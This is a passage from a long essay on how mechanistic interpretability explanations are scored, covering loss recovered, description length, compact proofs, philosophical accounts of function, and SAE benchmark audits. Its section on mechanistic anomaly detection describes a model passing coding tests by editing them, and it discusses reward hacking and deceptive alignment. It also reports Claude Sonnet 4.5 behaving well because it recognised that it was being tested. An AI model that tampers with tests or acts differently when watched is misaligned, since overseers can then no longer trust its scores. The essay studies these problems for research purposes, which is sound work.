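Loss recovered depends on the labels, so relabelling the data can change an explanation's score even though the network stays the same. The earlier network adds four numbers and then adds 2, and the false claim that it ignores the fourth number recovered 100% of the loss. If the labels were the sum plus 2, the network would be perfect, but half of the swaps that the false claim permits would make its answer wrong by 2. The mean error would be 1, compared with about 5.8 for shuffled labels, so the false claim would recover about 83% of the loss.

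For a language model, the label is the token that came next in some text. If the text repeats a common misconception, a model that predicts the misconception gets a lower loss than one that predicts the truth.

In a compact proof, the researcher chooses which score to average, and that score sets the standard for correct behaviour. The same method could therefore in principle show how often a network names the smallest of four numbers instead of the largest. The proof guarantees the average, but not that the score measures anything worthwhile. Mechanistic estimates have the same limitation. A researcher at ARC says its plan for aligning powerful AI would need a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, are. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

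KL divergence and interchange intervention accuracy judge an explanation against the network's own outputs, so they can detect errors in the explanation but not in the network.

Description length separates what is regular in a network from what someone has to list case by case. A fault can be regular too, so description length doesn't show whether something is correct or broken.

### Regular faults and rare successes

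The network that adds 2 to every correct sum has 2,000 possible inputs. A description of its outputs can give the rule for the sum and then the offset, which takes 4 bits if there are 16 possible offsets. A description without the offset would have to correct all 2,000 answers. The shortest description therefore includes the fault as part of the algorithm, and is at most a few bits longer than the description of a network that adds correctly. By this measure, a researcher understands both networks equally well.

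Now suppose that another network, given the same task, adds the three digits and ignores the fourth number, which is always 1 or −1. Its answers are wrong except on five scattered inputs, where it does include the fourth number. Its shortest description is probably "add the first three numbers", plus about 48 bits to locate the five exceptions. In a better network the exceptions would be mistakes, but a researcher who dismissed them as noise here would discard everything the network gets right.

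Sparse autoencoders can also leave out what a model does correctly in rare cases. In the earlier GPT-2 example, a dictionary item takes 5,376 bits to state. If each use saves 20 bits, the item has to be used 269 times before it shortens the whole description. A situation that arises once in ten million tokens comes up about 100 times in a billion, so on that much data the shortest description would leave the item out, even if it represented what the model needed to respond correctly.

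In practice, regularity is some evidence of correctness. Training on accurate labels rewards right answers, so the regular part of a trained network is often the part that works. The networks that pick the largest number follow a correct rule, and their irregular exceptions to it are mistakes. But this inference depends on knowing how the researchers trained the networks. A network trained on labels that were always 2 too high would learn the offset just as regularly.

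### Polanyi on broken machines

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described a similar gap between how a machine works and whether it is working. In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), he argued that two kinds of principle control a machine. The laws of physics and chemistry govern its materials, and its design restricts those materials so that they serve a purpose. He called such restrictions boundary conditions and pointed out that the laws do not determine them. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, for example, he chose the angle, and the laws of mechanics would have allowed any other.

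When a machine breaks, its materials still obey the laws of physics but are no longer restricted in the way the working machine restricted them. A complete physical description of a broken clock therefore shows no violation of those laws, and a reader needs to know what clocks are for to see that anything has gone wrong.

In a neural network, arithmetic takes the place of physics. If someone sets the weights of an important attention head to zero, the computer still carries out every multiplication and addition correctly. A person can detect the damage only by comparing the network's outputs with what they wanted.

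Polanyi similarly argued that an unlikely arrangement of letters on a page could be a message or a jumble. Its improbability, counted in bits, therefore measures how much information the page might contain, not how much it does contain. The bits in a network's weights could likewise record something useful or an accident of training.

He also drew the much stronger conclusion that the structure of living things transcends physics and chemistry, but the point about broken machines doesn't depend on it. A network's weights and input together determine every activation and output, so a low-level description can account for all of its behaviour, but it doesn't classify any of that behaviour as a failure.

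### Kripke on adding badly

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone is adding. He defines another function, "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has never added numbers as large as 57, all their past answers fit both functions. When they are asked for 68 + 57, the correct answer is 125 if they were adding, but 5 if they were using quus.

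*Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case closer to the network with the offset. Someone answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Most people would say this person adds badly. But if we work out which function a person means only from the answers they tend to give, this person is correctly computing the sum minus 1.

Kripke also applied the argument to machines, in a long footnote and in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. His target was functionalism, which in one version treats mental states as states of a program running on the brain. Real machines jam, wear out and run out of memory, so none matches its program perfectly. It is circular to say that a machine multiplies if it would give the right product whenever it worked properly, because working properly means following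 its program, and the question was which program it has.

Burgess concludes that a physical object malfunctions only relative to a chosen program. He invents "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers up to some enormous limit and zero beyond it. A machine that does this is a faulty multiplier but a perfect nultiplier. Similarly, in the small transformers that Yip and colleagues studied, 0 is the right answer to 58 + 1 only because the researchers chose addition modulo 59 as the task.

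Description length could rule out quaddition, since addition is simpler. Burgess reports that Kripke considered appealing to simplicity but doubted it would work, because nobody had worked out the relevant measure and because any human measure would itself need interpreting, which risks circularity. Researchers can reduce the first worry for networks by fixing a description language in advance. But preferring simple functions helps only against complicated alternatives. The sum plus 2 is almost as simple as the sum, and it matches the faulty network's outputs exactly, so description length would select the fault as the network's function.

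Another reply is to look inside the machine. The philosopher Edward Feser accepts Kripke's argument in *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), but several commenters objected that anyone who understands a computer can inspect its wiring and see whether it is adding or quadding. Interpretability researchers try to do this, and the objection is partly right, because inspection can rule out alternatives that a record of outputs can't. If a network compared its inputs with 57, a good explanation would include the comparison even if no test had used numbers that large.

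But we can't learn what a machine should do by inspecting it, only what it will do. One of the commenters noted that every practical computer eventually runs out of digits. An eight-bit counter, for example, goes from 255 back to 0. The wiring explains this completely, but we can't tell from it whether the counter was meant to do ordinary addition, which it can only do up to 255, or addition modulo 256, which it does perfectly.

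Even the name of a logic gate depends on a convention. A gate that outputs a high voltage when either input is high is an OR gate if high means "true", and an AND gate if high means "false". Researchers can read a language model's outputs because a fixed table links them to tokens, but they have no such table for the activations inside.

### What a part is for

One of Feser's commenters objected that a cow's physical features obviously can show whether it is sick. A vet can tell from them, but does so by knowing how healthy cows work and what keeps them alive. Philosophers have proposed two accounts of function that make this kind of knowledge explicit.

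Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), bases function on history. Roughly, a part's function is the effect of its predecessors that explains why parts of that kind exist now. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. The thumping sound did not help, so it is not a function. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it is defective.

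In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins defines a part's function, without reference to its history, as what the part contributes to whichever capacity of the whole system we have chosen to analyse. The heart's function is pumping if we are analysing circulation, but it could be making a sound if we are analysing how the body lets a doctor check the pulse with a stethoscope.

Burgess doubts that natural selection can provide purposes, because it involves no agent and no design. In his view, Darwinians can say that the heart moves blood but not that this is what the heart is for. Millikan defines function by what was selected, so her account doesn't require anyone to have intended anything. But Burgess doubts that a function defined this way can determine how a part ought to work.

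*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) defines one kind of malfunction as an artefact's failure to do what it is supposed to do. If a copying error changes one of a network's weights, the damaged copy is clearly faulty compared with the original file. The original has no earlier file to differ from, so a flaw it learned in training is not a fault by this comparison.

### A head that suppresses the right answer

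GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the correct name's score in the Mary-and-John task, so a researcher who looked only at that task might call them broken. But one of them could work like the head in Neel Nanda's example, which reduces the probability of words that other heads were about to copy.

This could be useful if the other heads are overconfident. Suppose that they give an earlier name a probability of 95% in a certain kind of sentence, and all other words together get 5%. In ordinary text, the name is right 80% of the time. The suppressing head lowers its probability to 80%. Treating the choice as simply the name or something else gives these average losses in bits:

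| Text | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Mary-and-John prompts, where the name is always right | 0.07 | 0.32 |

On Cummins's account, the head's function depends on the capacity under study. The head contributes to the capacity to predict ordinary text and to the capacity to get Mary-and-John prompts wrong, but it has no function in an analysis of how GPT-2 completes those prompts correctly, because it only hinders correct completion. Critics object that this is too permissive, because almost any part contributes to some capacity. The account also has trouble with damage, because if the head stopped suppressing anything, it would no longer contribute to prediction and would seem to have lost its function rather than to be failing at it.

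Most tests of circuits follow Cummins's approach, since the researcher chooses a task and measures what each part contributes to it. But measuring a part's contribution does not identify its role. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare ablation with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing normally, but a finch with permanent damage to that region recovers. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions. Backup heads complicate ablation in language models in a similar way.

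Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which quantities should change and which should not. If the head suppresses copying, it should lower a name's score when earlier heads have raised it and do little when they haven't. Finding this pattern would support the claim about the head's role, but would not show whether suppression is good.

Millikan's account gives a more definite answer, if we extend it from evolution to training. The head's function is to suppress overconfident copying, because training kept that behaviour for lowering the loss on ordinary text. On a Mary-and-John prompt, the head performs this function and makes the answer worse. It would malfunction if it failed to suppress such copying in the kind of sentence where suppression had helped during training.

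This verdict is open to question because training is only loosely like natural selection. It adjusts all the weights together and does not choose between rival heads. Training may also fail to determine a single function for a head. Feser summarises an objection from the philosopher Jeff Buechner that, for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. Similarly, "suppress repeated names" and "suppress repeated words" would have lowered the training loss equally if the two rarely differed in the training text. The head's weights might show which description fits, but not which effect training selected it for if both effects always occurred together.

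A network's weights also don't show its history. Suppose that one network acquired its weights through training and another acquired the same weights by chance. On Millikan's account, only the trained network's parts have functions. Any measure based only on weights, inputs and outputs would give an explanation the same score for both networks. ARC's surprise accounting comes closer to using history because it compares an explanation with the amount of selection in training, but it leaves out what the selection was for.

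The most serious problem for safety is that training can select for something nobody wanted. If a grader has a flaw and training rewards a model for exploiting it, then on Millikan's account the parts that exploit the flaw are working correctly, because they do what training selected them for.

### Removing transistors one at a time

For most brains and language models, researchers can't check a claim about a part's role against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to the processor from the Atari video game console, which engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which an earlier project had reconstructed from microscope images.

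In one experiment, researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. A researcher might conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors".

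That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that a particular game needs as it starts. A transistor that matters only for *Donkey Kong* among these three games could matter for many others. Some of the 1,565 transistors that showed no effect may also be necessary later in a game, since the simulation covered only the start of each game, with nobody playing.

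Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Other methods recovered real signals, including the chip's clock and the switch between reading and writing memory. But none revealed how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders, and how adders help carry out instructions.

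Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can create a similar condition by training small networks on one task. In language models, backup components may make removing one component even less informative.

The experiment's standard for damage also came from outside the chip. The researchers counted removing a transistor as harmful if a game failed to appear, and they knew that the console was supposed to show games. If they had received a chip with a faulty adder and no manual, the same tests could have found the transistors that the faulty sums depended on, but would not have shown that the sums were wrong. Jonas and Kording also discuss being able to fix a broken system as a criterion of understanding, which likewise requires knowing what the system should do.

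### Predicting failures from the mechanism

An explanation can sometimes predict where a network will fail without needing a label for each input. In the networks that pick the largest number, the way the attention head works suggests that errors will be more common when several inputs are just below the maximum. A researcher can test this by comparing the failure rate in those cases with the rate in other cases.

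The prediction still requires someone to specify that the network should name the largest number. Without that goal, the head just takes a weighted average, which it does without error on every input. Calling its method a heuristic also assumes a goal.

But stating a goal once is much easier than labelling 16.8 million answers. With the goal and the mechanism, a researcher can look for likely failures where nobody has checked the answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the object in a sentence can lead GPT-2 to the wrong name. An object such as a bone should not change who receives it, so a researcher could treat that influence as a fault and look for it in new prompts.

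The mechanism may also suggest a goal. For example, a head that gives more attention to larger numbers and copies them looks like an imperfect way to find the largest. This inference treats the network as an approximation of a simple function, so Kripke's problem returns when two simple functions are close together. The network with the offset might be an imperfect adder or a perfect device for adding four numbers and 2. It uses the same method on every input, so its mechanism gives no reason to expect a failure on any particular input.

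### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Labels can also fail when a model fools the person or program that supplies them. Suppose automatic tests grade a model's code. The tests usually pass because the code works, but on one task they pass because the model has changed them. The model gets a perfect score in both cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to tell these cases apart by explaining why the model scores well on a set of normal cases, then checking whether the same reason accounts for a high score on a new case.

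The researcher at ARC writes that this would solve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different aims. But the researcher cannot say how it would work, and nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it studies why models get a low loss.

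If the method worked, it could show that an output arose in an unusual way, which would be valuable when the output looks right to everyone and passes every test. It would not show that the output was wrong, because an unusual problem may require an unusual approach. The method would never flag the network that always adds 2, since the fault is part of how that network normally works. For the network with five correct answers, it might flag only those five.

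Researchers set the standard of correctness when they choose the normal cases. If the model had tampered with the tests in all of those cases, tampering would be the usual reason for a high score, and the detector would not flag it. Researchers would therefore need an independent reason to trust the normal cases, but they would not have to judge every later output.

They would also have to decide when two reasons count as the same. The honest and dishonest cases have the same reason if the description is coarse enough, since in both the model edited some files and the tests then passed, but with a fine enough description no two tasks share a reason and every output is an anomaly.

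## Whether the measures agree with each other and with practical use

The same explanation of a network can score very differently on different measures. The best example is the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, because researchers have both ablated parts of them and proved theorems about them.

### One explanation, several scores

The explanation is that the attention head favours larger numbers, whatever their position, and copies what it attends to. To test the claim about position, Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. If we calculate loss recovered from accuracy, with a random guess among the 64 answers as the baseline, the score is

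(0.9993 − 0.0156) / (0.9992 − 0.0156) = 100.01%.

Yet the short proofs that use the full explanation guarantee an average accuracy of only about 0.3 to 0.7.

The main reason is that ablation tests typical behaviour, while a proof that doesn't check every ordering has to assume the most harmful one. Position changes an attention score by about 0.31 on average, and each step up in the input number adds about 1.24. Suppose position lowers the largest number's score by 0.31 and raises the score of the number one below it by 0.31. The largest number would then get 1.9 times as much attention as the smaller one, instead of 3.4 times. Three copies of the smaller number would together draw 1.6 times as much attention as the largest, instead of 0.9 times. In the real networks, position helps on some inputs, hurts on others, and rarely changes the answer, and ablation measures that net effect.

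The two scores also cover different amounts of the explanation. The ablation removed only one small term, while the short proofs also have to bound the rest of the network. The cubic proof gives a fairer comparison because it assumes the worst case for position but analyzes the other parts in more detail. Its bound is 0.953, so the worst-case assumption lowers the bound by at most 0.05. Most of the drop to 0.7 or below comes from the short proofs' less detailed treatment of the rest of the network.

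Description length can support either conclusion. The explanation is short if it only has to account for the networks' accuracy, but about as long as the weights if it has to reproduce every mistake.

Average and worst-case scores can differ even within one kind of ablation test. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which each of three published circuits differed most from the full model under resampling. On those inputs, the Mary-and-John circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation failed to behave like the full model.

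### What each measure rewards and costs

| Measure | Rewards | Ignores | Cost | Largest network with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Keeping the average loss low | Length, and what each part computes | Minutes for one sparse autoencoder | GPT-4, for activations at one site |
| Causal scrubbing | Correct claims about which inputs are interchangeable | Length, vagueness, and errors that cancel | Many runs on mixed inputs, and a detailed hypothesis | A two-layer language model without MLPs |
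| Description length | Short statements that need few corrections | Whether a person can understand them | Training a dictionary or splitting up the weights | GPT-2, for activations at one site |
| Compact proof | A high guaranteed score from few operations | The work of finding the proof | A proof written by hand for each kind of network | One-layer transformers |
| Mechanistic estimate | An accurate average for little compute | Which inputs fail, and whether a person can follow the method | New mathematics for each kind of structure | Random networks 256 neurons wide; trained transformers with 8,320 weights |

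The strictest measures have worked only on small networks. Loss recovered has been used on the largest networks, partly because it is lenient. Causal scrubbing is stricter than loss recovered, but *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that it still doesn't test specificity.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, states that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available metrics. One such metric would require a circuit to pass causal scrubbing with no loss of performance. The essay treats the zeros as a good sign because they leave plenty of room to measure progress. But these metrics can't help researchers choose between existing techniques, so researchers have to use weaker metrics for now.

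### Better scores and better results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by loss recovered at a given number of active items. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team calls this a tactical error. Its new designs improved the score, but the team didn't know what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested the connection directly. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 items. The benchmark has eight measures:

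- Loss recovered, compared at the same number of active items.
- Automated interpretability. A language model describes an item from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will.
- Sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few items can identify a known concept, such as a text's language.
- Feature absorption, which occurs when an item for a general concept fails to respond because a more specific item has taken over some of its cases. For example, an item for words starting with S might miss 5% of them.
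- Unlearning, which tests whether suppressing certain items removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge.
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing some items can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal. A classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and the experimenter tries to stop this by removing a few items.
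- Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the items for one category makes that category harder to recognise without affecting the others.

The best SAEs by loss recovered were often not the best by other measures. The main exception to the usual ranking was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to learn general and specific concepts together. With a typical number of active items, it recovered less of the loss than two of the other designs but did best on five of the eight measures.

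Larger dictionaries showed the same conflict. Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 items generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design. But it made absorption worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAEs, and most other designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split concepts into too many pieces. For example, in the earlier SAE with one item for birds and another for all other animals, removing only the second item would leave part of the concept "animal" behind.

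The benchmark mostly shows which SAEs are better than others, not whether SAEs are the best tool. Other methods beat them on several of the tasks. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and demographic groups less well. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary. Some of these researchers also explored a test based on description length, but the benchmark does not include it.

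### Checks on the benchmarks

If the practical measures are unreliable, we can learn little about loss recovered from their disagreement with it. David Chanin, one of the benchmark's creators, later checked several of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found serious problems with spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. With 500 items removed, scores on both fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

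Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which let him construct a dictionary that was perfect by design. This dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, even at the standard setting of ten removed items. At the same setting, scores on targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

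These were two of the five measures that had favoured the Matryoshka design. Of the other three, sparse probing tracked the true quality of the artificial SAEs fairly well. RAVEL's main score hardly changed when Chanin repeated the test, but he couldn't check it against known features. He didn't audit the third, absorption. The evidence that loss recovered misses something important is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but it doesn't depend only on the two faulty measures.

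The audit also found that the measures agree less when the SAEs being compared are similar. The correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. Researchers usually want to compare similar designs, and which design ranks highest then depends largely on the choice of measure and often on the random seed.

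A more basic check is whether a measure can distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features, which contribute most of the variance.

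On real language models, the researchers trained SAEs in which they fixed either the dictionary items or the encoder at random values, or kept each item close to a random starting direction. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
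| Changing facts, as in RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline that keeps items near their starting directions is less random than it sounds. An item has to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline can therefore learn a good deal. Its high scores show that an SAE can score well even when its dictionary has to stay close to random directions, but they don't prove that the measures reward randomness.

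*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a similar problem with SAEs for an image model. One existing metric hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations, and another gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained one. The paper's own metrics, which match items to concepts people labelled in the images, did distinguish the trained SAEs.

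Some studies find that the usual scores are related to other qualities. *MedSAE* (2025) reports that, for a medical image model, SAEs that reconstructed activations better tended to have features more closely tied to particular classes. But when very few features were active, they became less specific again.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared automated interpretability with steering, which means adding an item's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, and a judge model rated whether the steered text included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. When the researchers selected the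 items that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved a lot and the correlation fell to about zero. Descriptions of what activates an item may therefore be a poor guide to what amplifying it does.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

If no score reliably predicts usefulness, researchers could test usefulness directly, as Shlegeris proposed. For example, they could try using an explanation to find inputs that break the network.

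The explanation of the largest-number networks suggests looking for mistakes among inputs with close rivals, such as the 6.9% that the shorter proofs set aside. If all the mistakes were in that 6.9%, a researcher who searched only there would find them about 14 times as often as one who searched at random. That would be a practical benefit, and easier to interpret than a percentage of loss recovered.

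A program could find a network's mistakes without anyone understanding the network. It would repeatedly change an input and keep any change that reduced the right answer's lead. Finding mistakes with the help of an explanation therefore counts in the explanation's favour only if it works better than methods like this.

The DeepMind team now uses similar tests, which it calls proxy tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team says it learned far more from such tests than from its earlier scores.

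Its main example of useful interpretability involves Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This result was valuable, but it didn't require explaining how the model recognises a test.

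*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* criticises the pragmatic approach, comparing fixes that nobody understands to changing a program's settings until it works again, with no way to tell when it will fail. Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate goals, and that in practice pursuing the metric displaces understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the shift to the pragmatic approach but warns that a proxy task may drift further from the real goal the more researchers optimise for it. The DeepMind team guards against this by choosing only tasks on which success would convince them that they had made progress towards that goal.

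One reply to the ambitious essay questions whether full understanding is possible. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it changes the answer. The reply's author used to hope that people could at least reach fairly robust answers, but backup heads and heads that suppress the right answer have made this hard in practice.

Some tasks test understanding more directly than others. Anthropic evaluates explanations of a model's behaviour by whether they help predict how the behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt. A vague explanation is harder to pass off as a good one here, because it has to cover cases nobody has tried yet. But the test still looks only at outputs, so it can't distinguish two methods that respond to every edit in the same way. Anthropic also found that models trained to predict how such edits affect their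 own behaviour could do so in new settings, which shows that good predictions don't require a person to understand the mechanism.

### Accuracy and simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical usefulness as one of many reasons to prefer an explanation. Their explanatory virtues framework lists qualities that philosophers of science have associated with true theories, including accuracy, simplicity and several that the numerical measures mostly leave out.

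An explanation must first meet four conditions. It has to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, describe a chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that qualify, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues the most important:

- Simplicity, which could mean few parts, few bits or a short program. These can rank explanations differently, and the field has not settled on one.
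- Fruitfulness, meaning success on data that weren't available when someone devised the explanation. Usefulness on a practical task is one form of it.
- Being hard to vary, meaning that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity.

They define the last one mathematically. An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

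where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. If we measure both terms in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total description, although a completely different explanation might still be shorter.

Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how much an explanation connects separate observations. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the data's joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of one half, but implies that they always happen together. Their joint probability is one half and the product of their separate probabilities is one quarter, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. An explanation that treated the events as independent would have a co-explanation of 0 bits.

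Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to compare four methods. They rate each method on each virtue as good, moderate or poor, without adding up the ratings:

- Clustering, which groups similar inputs or activations, does worst. It simplifies the network's behaviour and makes testable predictions, but doesn't describe causes.
- SAEs make testable predictions and use the same dictionary for many activations. But researchers can add items without much justification, and some items may hardly affect the network's output, so the explanations may be easy to vary.
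- Circuits describe causes and make predictions about interventions. But researchers usually study each circuit separately, with few general laws about which circuits to expect or how they relate.
- Compact proofs do best, because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly and favour precise explanations of causes.

The methods are not quite comparable, because the first three produce explanations, while compact proofs evaluate explanations that researchers found in other ways. The ratings are also judgements about what each method encourages, so a particular circuit could be a better explanation than a particular proof.

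The ranking is also the reverse of how well the methods scale to large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative proofs about much larger models a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but acknowledge nobody knows how to produce them. SAEs, which they rate lower, already work on some of the largest models researchers have studied.
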